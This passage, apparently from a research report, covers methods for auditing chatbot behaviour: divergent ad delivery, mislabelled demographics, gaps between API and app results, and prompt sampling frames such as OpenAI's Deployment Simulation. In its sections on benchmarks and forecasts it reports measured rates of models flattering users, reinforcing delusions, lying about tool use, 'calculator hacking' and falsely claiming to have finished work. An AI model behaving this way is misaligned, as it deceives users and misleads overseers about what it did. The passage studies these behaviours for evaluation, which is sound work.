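|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
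| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewelry stores) |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is about equally qualified to deliver groceries, so if Facebook shows the Instacart ad to relatively more women than the Domino's ad, qualifications are unlikely to be the reason. The researchers ran the two ads in each pair at the same time, on three audiences. In all nine comparisons on Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women reached relatively more women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant gap, and the ninth showed a small one in the opposite direction.

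The advertiser's objective could also have caused the Facebook gap. The researchers had asked for people likely to apply, and men and women may differ in how often they respond to such ads. So they repeated the test with the "reach" objective, under which Facebook tries to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps became smaller, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job remained significant. The advertiser's request may have widened the gap, but it was not the only cause. We cannot tell from this design whether Facebook's predictions were accurate. Women may really have been more interested in the Instacart job, though that would not make them more qualified for it.

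The contrast with LinkedIn is less certain than the contrast between ads. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, using lists like those of Ali and colleagues. LinkedIn also hides a viewer's county when very few people there have seen an ad, so gender was unknown for between 31% and 44% of views in the runs that *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* breaks down. In one of these runs, women made up 49% of the known views of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad. Each ad had fewer than 500 known views, so only a gap of about 6.5 points or more would have been statistically significant. LinkedIn probably did not have a gap as large as Facebook's, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

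### Two versions, two audiences

Advertisers and researchers often compare two versions of an ad in an A/B test, which assigns each version to a separate group of users. Even if the platform forms the groups at random, its delivery system still decides which members of each group see the ad. It may show a version with a bodybuilder to the men in one group and a version with lipstick to the women in the other. This problem, called divergent delivery, can make one ad seem better than another when they are equally good.

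Suppose men click on either version of an ad 2% of the time and women 4%. If version A's audience is 80% men and version B's is 20% men, A's click rate will be 2.4% and B's will be 3.6%. B appears to be 50% more effective, although neither men nor women click on it more often than on A. Reweighting both audiences to equal numbers of men and women would give 3% for each version. But the delivery system also selects on traits that the platform does not report, and an experimenter can't reweight for those.

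In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch and colleagues (2025) found that the audiences of competing ad versions were clearly unbalanced across 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms. They found no meaningful imbalance across 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare people who are eligible to see an ad with a control group that gets no ad. Because a Lift test counts everyone eligible, whether or not the ad reached them, the delivery system can't change who is in the comparison.

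Burtch and colleagues describe divergent delivery as intentional, since it shows advertisers how an ad will perform in practice. An advertiser who wants the most clicks should count the effect of delivery as part of the result, but researchers who want to know how an image or a sentence affects the same reader need a different estimand, which an ordinary A/B test does not provide. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on the effect of social media comments, cites Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) and Braun and Schwartz (2025) on this problem. To limit it, the experimenters chose reach over engagement as their objective. That probably helped, but delivery of the job ads on Facebook was still skewed under the reach objective, and Burtch and colleagues found no setting that guarantees balance.

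### When the labels are wrong

Auditors who infer race or gender inevitably misclassify some people. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann examined how these errors affect an audit. They used a common method to infer race from surname and address for 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. About 47% of the people the method labeled Black were white, and about 14% of those it labeled white were Black.

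Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the true rates at which an ad reaches groups A and B. Let $e_A$ be the share of people labeled A who really belong to B, and $e_B$ the share of people labeled B who really belong to A. If delivery depends on a person's true group and not on the label, the gap between the labeled groups is

$$\big[(1-e_A)\,r_A+e_A\,r_B\big]-\big[(1-e_B)\,r_B+e_B\,r_A\big]\;=\;(1-e_A-e_B)\,(r_A-r_B).$$

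This shrinkage is called attenuation. With the error rates above, and leaving out the 3% in each labeled group who were neither Black nor white, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-0.47-0.14=0.39$. Suppose an ad reaches 6% of Black users and 10% of white users, a gap of 4 points. The measured rates are then 7.88% for people labeled Black and 9.44% for those labeled white, a gap of only 1.56 points. The auditor needs roughly six and a half times as many people to detect this smaller gap, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap.

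If there is no true gap, such errors do not create one. But their direction is predictable only under the formula's assumption. If the Black users whom the method labels white differ from other Black users in where they live and which ads they see, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Imana and colleagues mention a study of Uber users in which inferred race produced errors in both directions.

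An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap by the factor, which turns 1.56 back into 4. The division enlarges the random error by the same proportion, so it corrects the size of the gap without strengthening the evidence for it. Imana and colleagues use a more elaborate correction because platforms report only totals. In simulations, it detected gaps that the uncorrected test missed. But their significance test treats the corrected counts as direct observations. They acknowledge that they did not model uncertainty in the error rates, so real audits may produce more false alarms than the simulations suggest.

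More accurate labels reduce this problem. When the researchers raised the minimum probability for accepting a label from 50% to 70%, the share of people labeled Black who were white fell from 47% to 38%. But the higher threshold also excludes people whose race is hard to infer from their names and addresses, so the audit no longer describes them.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot providers also make choices that affect the result after an evaluator submits a prompt. A user's plan, a usage limit or a safety filter can change which model answers. Two prompts that differ in one sensitive word may reach different models, just as two ads that differ in one image reach different audiences. Users do receive different answers, but comparing those answers does not show how either model responds to the word. To measure that, an evaluator has to hold the model fixed.

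A problem much like divergent delivery can arise when a provider tests a new model on a random half of its users. If the new model frustrates people with medical questions, they may send fewer messages. The rate of harmful answers per message could then fall because fewer of the messages are risky, even if the new model answers each risky question no better. An evaluator can avoid this by giving both models the same messages, or by counting the harmful answers received by everyone assigned to each model, much as a Lift test counts everyone eligible. The second method measures the combined effect of changes in the answers and in how people use the model.

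Measured differences between groups are also attenuated when an evaluator guesses who the users are, for example by inferring their age from what they write. Suppose 30% of the users labeled as minors are adults, and 5% of those labeled as adults are minors. A true gap of 10 points in the rate of unsafe answers would appear as 6.5 points if the labeling mistakes were unrelated to the answers. They may well be related, because teenagers who write like adults are likely to be mislabeled and may also receive the answers that the chatbot gives to adults.

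Chatbot tests can also interfere with each other. Datta and colleagues' browsers shared a pool of ads, and a chatbot evaluator's questions may share an account's memory and usage limits. Someone who sends several hundred questions from one subscription could reach its limit, be switched to a fallback model, and measure that model for the rest of the test. Running the conditions side by side in small blocks, as Datta and colleagues did, keeps such changes from affecting one condition more than another. If the app shows which model gave each answer, recording it would reveal a switch.

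The auctions and budgets that complicate ad audits don't affect chatbot evaluations. No one bids to answer a chatbot user's question, and answering one user doesn't spend an advertiser's budget in a way that changes what the next user gets. Anyone with an account can also send a chatbot the same message again and change one thing at a time, whereas an ad auditor can't make Facebook show an ad to a particular person.

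## Does testing through a programming interface measure what chatbot users receive?

The API and the chat app are two access surfaces, or ways to reach a model. Researchers began comparing them systematically only in 2025 and 2026.

### The same prompts by both routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons between March and May 2026. They tested seven systems: two ChatGPT models, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They took 1,458 prompts from nine benchmarks and sent each one five times through the browser and five times through the API. They switched off memory and, where possible, tools. Gemini's web search could not be switched off, so they told the model not to use it. Their software waited until every browser session and API request was ready, then sent them within seconds of each other, much as the search auditors had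 done.

The researchers estimated the gap with a mixed-effects model. The model starts with a baseline chance of a correct answer, then adds adjustments for the system, benchmark and question difficulty, as well as a bonus for using the API. The bonus can differ between benchmarks, and its average is the main result.

That average was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6 for benchmarks of the same general kind as the nine tested. The interval is wide mainly because there were only nine. When the researchers kept those benchmarks fixed and resampled only the questions, they got 3.2 points and an interval from 2.8 to 3.6, which applies only to those nine benchmarks. Neither interval covers other chatbots, because the model has no term for differences in the bonus between systems.

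| Benchmark | What it tests | Average API advantage (points) | Range across systems | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.2 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School math problems | 1.6 | 0.1 to 5.0 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.9 | −3.0 to 3.3 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 1.5 | −0.4 to 4.0 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 2.9 | 0.0 to 8.7 | 0.96 |
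| WinoGrande | Resolving ambiguous references | 5.3 | −1.7 to 19.0 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 2.1 | −2.5 to 4.6 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert-level facts | 3.9 | 1.7 to 9.8 | 0.96 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever asks | 11.9 | −3.0 to 28.4 | 0.50 |

The API scored higher than the app in 52 of the 63 system-benchmark pairs, and the app scored higher in seven. Two of those seven differences were statistically significant, both for GPT 5.3 Instant (on HellaSwag and BBQ). Much of the average gap between the API and the app comes from AITA, and the gap on the other eight benchmarks averages 2.3 points.

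AITA is also the benchmark closest to a behavior that matters to ordinary users. Each item pairs a post about a personal conflict with a rewritten version in which the poster is in the wrong. A model that sides with the poster both times is agreeing with whoever asks. On the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app, so an evaluator who used only the API would have reported about half the app's rate.

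The apps were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two answers to the same question by the same route are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the apps. Agreement fell most for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where accuracy also fell from 94% through the API to 75% through the app. That accuracy gap had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five runs, while chance variation in individual answers would produce about 4 points on a test of 133 questions. Something else probably changed between runs, such as the account or the model behind it.

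Wang and colleagues looked for differences between accounts, but only on BBQ and without GPT 5.4 Thinking. They found no significant differences, although scores on three ChatGPT accounts ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%, a spread almost as large as the average gap between the API and the app. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 84% on all three accounts in this check, compared with 93.1% on the same questions in the main app runs. The researchers do not explain this nine-point difference. They also describe their method inconsistently, saying in one place that every question had a new chat and in another that the BBQ questions shared a session. A separate test with single-question chats gave nearly the same scores for two models, so this inconsistency probably matters little on BBQ.

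The systems' rankings also changed. The average correlation between their order through the API and their order in the apps was 0.52, where 1 means an identical order. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the app. Some of this reordering may be noise, because there is no correlation between two rounds of API testing to compare with the 0.52. On GSM8K, all seven API scores lay within 1.2 points of each other, so a second round of API testing might also have ranked the systems differently. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores were far apart.

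### Rebuilding the app through the API

An evaluator could keep using the API and copy the app's settings if the gap came only from settings that developers can change. Wang and colleagues tried this with five of the systems by adding publicly circulated texts said to be the providers' system prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the apps' 94.8%.

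The system prompts did not close the accuracy gap. The researchers report that the average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. This is inconsistent with the 45 individual gaps they list, which average 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but neither set of figures shows a meaningful improvement.

If positive and negative gaps can cancel, however, adding the prompts reduces the average API advantage in those 45 results from 3.4 points to about 0.5. But the prompts often lowered scores on different benchmarks than the app did, or by different amounts. On AITA, Gemini's fast mode scored 86% through the plain API, 56% with the system prompt and 67% in the app. An evaluator who adds a circulated prompt might therefore estimate a broad average well and still misjudge any single behavior.

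Changing the temperature, or limiting random draws to the most likely tokens, never moved accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Changing how much the model reasoned had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. The researchers varied these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, so the settings could still contribute to the much larger gaps on WinoGrande and AITA.

Testing one setting at a time also misses effects that depend on several parts of the product. In *Caught in the Cascade*, Neumann and Singh (2025) argue that audits of models and of finished applications both overlook the "middle layers" between them, such as memory, system prompts and safety filters. In their example, a user tells a mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." Memory adds recent messages about deadlines, which trigger the chatbot's guidelines for workplace stress, and a safety filter then escalates the case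 as burnout. Removing any one layer might change the result, but testing the layers separately would not predict it.

The main limit of all these comparisons is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the app and the API use the same model version. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the closest model in the provider's developer documentation, so some of the gap may come from imperfect matches. This uncertainty is a serious problem for correcting API results, because no setting can turn one model version into another. It matters less for estimating what users receive, because tests run in the app use the version users get, whatever causes the gap.

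### The gap can run either way

Models don't always behave better through the API than in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers used the same 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in the app, where research assistants copied every message by hand. Two people graded each reply, scoring the strength of each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total score per reply.

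| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative behavior (such as reinforcing delusions or flattery) | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Positive behavior (such as pushback or suggesting help) | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, although with 14 conversations per condition its differences could be due to chance. The interface also affected the comparison between the two models, with GPT-5's negative score 85% lower than GPT-4o's through the API but 69% lower in the app. API testing should have worked well here, because OpenAI offers these two API models specifically to match what ChatGPT uses.

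The evidence on content moderation is weaker. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the API and the web app. They asked human annotators and two models which answer was more moderated, for example because it refused or withheld information. The table shows for how many statements each chose the web or the API answer. The remaining statements showed no difference or no moderation.

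| Who judged | Gemini: web | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: web | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web apps moderate more than the APIs, but only Claude's judgments show a difference clearly larger than chance, and the human annotators found almost no difference. ChatGPT's web answers were also about twice as long, which leaves more room for caveats that a model might count as moderation. By contrast, a separate classifier that rated each answer alone flagged more of Gemini's API answers (89%) than its web answers (78%). The researchers collected only one answer per statement by each route, so they could not measure how much answers vary when the same route is used again.

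Some moderation happens outside the model, so an evaluator who calls only the model may never encounter it. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) shows the web versions of Copilot and Gemini declining an election question in July 2024, and explains that an additional layer can block a response it classifies as risky. Other behaviors can also differ, in directions that are hard to guess. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires and reports that the API versions scored lower on hostility than the app versions.

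### Time, accounts and places belong in the sample

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with an August test that used the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. In October it showed more positive behavior than negative, although the model's name in the API had not changed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the grader or the simulated user is unlikely to explain the difference. The API name GPT-5 points to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the August results were for a version that ChatGPT no longer used in October.

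An evaluator should therefore sample across time by repeating the test in several waves. Suppose the true rate of a behavior varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a large test in one week has a standard error of 1 point from its choice of prompts. As an estimate of the long-run rate, that test has a standard error of $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}$, or about 3.2 points, and adding prompts in the same week could not bring it below 3. Spreading the same number of prompts over five randomly chosen weeks raises the variance from prompt choice in each week from 1 to 5, but the overall standard error falls to $\sqrt{(9+5)/5}$, or about 1.7 points.

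Waves can still miss short episodes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering, then withdrew it after a week. An auditor who tested on one random day each month would have had about a one-in-four chance of catching it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), built a system called AI Watchman to ask models about more than 400 social issues repeatedly and record when they refuse. Each wave should use the same core prompts and grader, since otherwise a change in either could look like a change in the chatbot. (Changes in what users ask require a separate update of the prompts.)

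The order of prompts within a wave should be random. Lipphardt and colleagues shuffled their statements, which prevents an update halfway through from affecting only one topic. The hour and the weekday seem to matter little. In tests by Wang and colleagues, they explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in correctness. But the researchers collected most benchmark results for each model within a few days, so the tests don't measure changes over months.

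Because providers run A/B tests, evaluators need to sample accounts as well. If a provider assigns a new feature to 5% of accounts, there is an 86% chance that none of three test accounts will have it, however many prompts each one sends. Evaluators also need to sample and weight each subscription plan separately. Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT and individual paid plans for Claude and Gemini, so their results may not apply to free users.

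A user's location can also affect the responses they receive. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 15 models unsafe questions in 12 languages from 13 places. An auditor who tests from one city cannot tell whether a refusal reflects a worldwide policy or a local one. Testing every combination of plan, region and week quickly becomes unmanageable, but an evaluator can test a random sample of combinations instead of only the most convenient one.

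### What stands in the way of testing the app

Apps are difficult to test at scale. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit. At that pace, one account would need about six days without a break to send the 7,290 prompts used for each system. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate a browser, but the sites blocked it, so they entered their prompts by hand.

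Automation can also change what an evaluator measures. One app turned long pasted text into a file attachment, so Wang and colleagues had their software type the prompts instead. A provider that detects a bot might also treat its account differently from a person's, and the evaluator would then measure the answers that bots receive.

Providers' terms of service may prohibit automated access, even for research. Companies therefore partly control who tests them, and other researchers may be unable to repeat an audit legally. Testing by hand reduces this problem but keeps samples small.

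A compromise is to send many prompts through the API and a random subset of them through the app as well. Suppose a behavior appears in 20% of 2,000 API answers, and in the subset its rate is 6 points higher in the app. The corrected estimate for the app is 26%, with a margin of error that depends heavily on the size of the subset. The evaluator has to measure the correction separately for each model and behavior, because the gaps on AITA varied too much between models for one model's correction to apply to another. Repeating the subset in each wave shows whether the correction still holds.

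Official research access would remove some of the legal risk. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to public data and, after vetting, to some private data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes that researchers outside Europe can apply, but platforms may screen applicants for public data. According to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), vetted access is limited to research on systemic risks to Europeans, and the legal meaning of "systemic risks" is still uncertain.

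Official research access to social media platforms can leave out much of what users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used artificial accounts to record over 4,000 posts from TikTok and Instagram feeds around elections, then looked for them through the companies' research APIs. They retrieved about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Many of the Instagram posts were missing because of a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta later lowered the threshold to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5% of the recorded Instagram posts.

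Deleted and moderated posts disappear from the research data even after many people have seen them. At the last check, 54% of the political posts from TikTok were still online, compared with 79% of the others. A researcher using the official data would therefore have undercounted political content, and probably harmful content too. Quotas also limit what researchers can collect. Meta, for example, allowed 1,000 queries a week. Bekavac and Mayer propose that the law explicitly permit researchers to collect public data independently, so that they can check what the platforms provide.

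For chatbots, access to public data would help little, because most conversations are private. Private logs could show what users received, but researchers could not use them to send the same prompt twice or change one setting at a time. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to provide an API that matches the chat app as closely as possible. Auditors would still have to compare the API with the app regularly, since OpenAI had already presented the API models in the Kirgis study as a match for ChatGPT.

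## Where should the prompts come from?

The choice of prompts can change a measured rate far more than the choice between testing the app and testing the API. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often GPT-5.4 wrote disallowed harassing content. It did so in 21% of its answers to prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave, and in about 0.06% of its answers in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Anyone who took 21% as the rate that users encounter would overstate it by a factor of about 330.

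### Four sampling frames

| Source of prompts | Main use | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by researchers or by a model | Controlled tests of a known risk | Uses that the writer did not think of |
| Prompts chosen because they cause failures | Stress tests | Ordinary conversations, and failures that only a new model has |
| Public chat logs | Studies that anyone can repeat | Most casual users, people unwilling to share, recent uses |
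| Production traffic | Estimating rates in a live product | People whose data the company can't or doesn't use |

Hand-written prompts tend to be tidier than real ones. Few benchmark writers would think to include a conversation consisting of a single greeting, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that such conversations made up 3% of a random sample from a public log.

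The public log was WildChat, the one researchers use most. *WildChat* (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and collected a million of them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the service needed no account and did not have ChatGPT's usual limits. It may therefore have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to see how much explicit material the model would write. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also suggests that the arrangement encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests.

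Those are guesses about motives, but there is direct evidence that WildChat's users are unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared them with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table shows what users active on ten days or fewer talked about.

| Share of conversations | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
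| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even these occasional WildChat users had the same interests as Copilot's heaviest users. But some of the contrast may be due to Copilot itself, since 62% of its conversations at the start of the study were simple lookups, as one would expect of a chatbot attached to a search engine.

A later WildChat release has 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of prompts in it built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. They dropped everything from September 2024 onward. An evaluator who sampled evenly from the whole release would partly be testing how a model handles batch jobs.

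Other public logs are unusual in different ways. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena and a demonstration site for the model Vicuna, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes the dataset's information about users as limited. ShareGPT contains conversations that people chose to share. *WildVis* (2024), which maps logs by topic, found a distinct cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat.

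Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Each person gave a complete export, so researchers can calculate rates per user as well as per message. But the participants all did paid micro-tasks online, 77% of the Indian participants were men, and the sample excludes people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

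### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that uses its production traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps.

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each message's conversation prefix and delete everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model write the next answer, in conditions as close to the live product as possible.
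4. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, then have a grader label each known kind. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare.

Every message has the same chance of selection, so the forecast is a per-message rate and heavy users dominate it. The method replays only one answer per conversation. (In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.)

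The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hate speech to claiming to work on a task in the background.

Even a sample of production traffic has gaps. The sample leaves out Temporary Chats, business accounts, OpenAI's employees, the API, the coding agent Codex, and people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also leaves out every conversation with a file attached, so it has no conversations in which someone uploads a blood test and asks what it means.

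The check against live traffic in step 5 has the same exclusions. A forecast could match the live rate and still be wrong for everyone left out. The check also uses the same graders for the forecast and the live traffic, so it can't reveal a mistake they make consistently.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

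Williams and colleagues also tested whether Deployment Simulation could predict if a behavior would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", the deliberately difficult set that produced the 21% figure. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

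Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremist content. Challenging Prompts recorded none from any of the models, so it predicted no change in all three cases and was wrong each time. That is a weakness in a test, but extremist content is so rare (at most 4.6 per 100,000 answers in live traffic) that the simulation's three correct predictions are probably based on only a few answers. Without this category, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Only four of the original 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

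For GPT-5.4, they also compared the forecast rates with a much simpler prediction, that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast $p$ against the observed share $\hat r$ with

$$L(p)=-\big[\hat r\ln p+(1-\hat r)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where lower is better. Deployment Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It therefore failed to beat the "no change" forecast overall. Three behaviors account for most of the difference.

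| Incidents per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, live ("no change") | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while predicting "no change" was too low by a factor of about three. The differences between the two methods in the other two rows nearly cancel, so without calculator hacking the methods would have performed almost equally well.

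Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the behaviors that mattered most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than a "no change" forecast for 8 of these 11 behaviors, against 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and a "no change" forecast is bound to be less accurate for behaviors whose rates change more. The simulation is more convincing as a warning that a behavior's rate is about to change than as a source of exact rates.

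It can also find problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of that model, the audit found the behavior. This is only one success, though, and the behavior was fairly common. At this scale, the method can't detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Old conversations and an imperfect copy of the product

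A replay can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the live product. Write $r(X)$ for model $X$'s live rate and $r(X\to Y)$ for its rate when it answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$. The error of the forecast then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}}_{\text{old prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}}_{\text{test environment}}$$

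The factors can partly cancel. If a behavior's live rate is 40 per 100,000, a poor environment might halve the measured rate to 20, and old prefixes might raise that by half, to 30. The forecast would be only 25% too low, despite two large errors.

Williams and colleagues measured both factors for GPT-5.4 by replaying its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the test answers with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this.

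This helps explain why the method predicted directions better than rates. To predict a direction, the researchers compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out. An evaluator could try to correct the rates the same way, by multiplying the old model's live rate by the simulated change, but this doesn't always help. With the published figures, it moves the harassment forecast from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the live rate of 63.4, but it moves the forecast for sexual content from 92 to 81, further from the live rate of 110.

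Tools are harder to copy than text because a web search returns different pages a month later, and letting an unreleased model edit live files could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. They then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one each time and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

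Old prefixes mattered less, but evaluators still have to decide how far back to sample. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so changes in what users asked can't explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from long periods and concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. Their live rate for GPT-5.4 has a similar limit because it comes from two weeks in March 2026.

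### A public log as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat dataset could substitute for it. They took 100,000 random conversations from the original release and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final answer. The resulting estimates of behavior rates differed from the live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

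That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Still, with an error of a factor of 2.44, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 could be estimated as 24 or 4, and individual estimates can be much further off. In Sheahan and Carroll's version of the test, which covered five models and 19 behaviors, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11.

The results were much worse for six behaviors connected with tools or longer tasks, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the average error they report across all eight misalignment categories, which is a factor of 3.6. The six behaviors make up most of those categories, and an error factor can't be less than 1, so errors 37 times larger would have pushed the average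 far higher. Their other accuracy measure also shows significantly worse results for the six, so the finding that these behaviors did worse is more trustworthy than the figure of 37. They probably did worse because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

An outside auditor should expect somewhat larger errors than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's researchers ran the WildChat prompts through the company's full production safety system and could read the models' private reasoning. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. An auditor who relies on the API would also have to deal with differences between the API and the app.

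A poor choice of prompts may distort rankings of models less than it distorts measured failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned answer. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may reflect how well-behaved a model is in general. If so, either set of prompts could identify the better model, but neither ranking would show how often a model fails.

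### Prompts that look like a test

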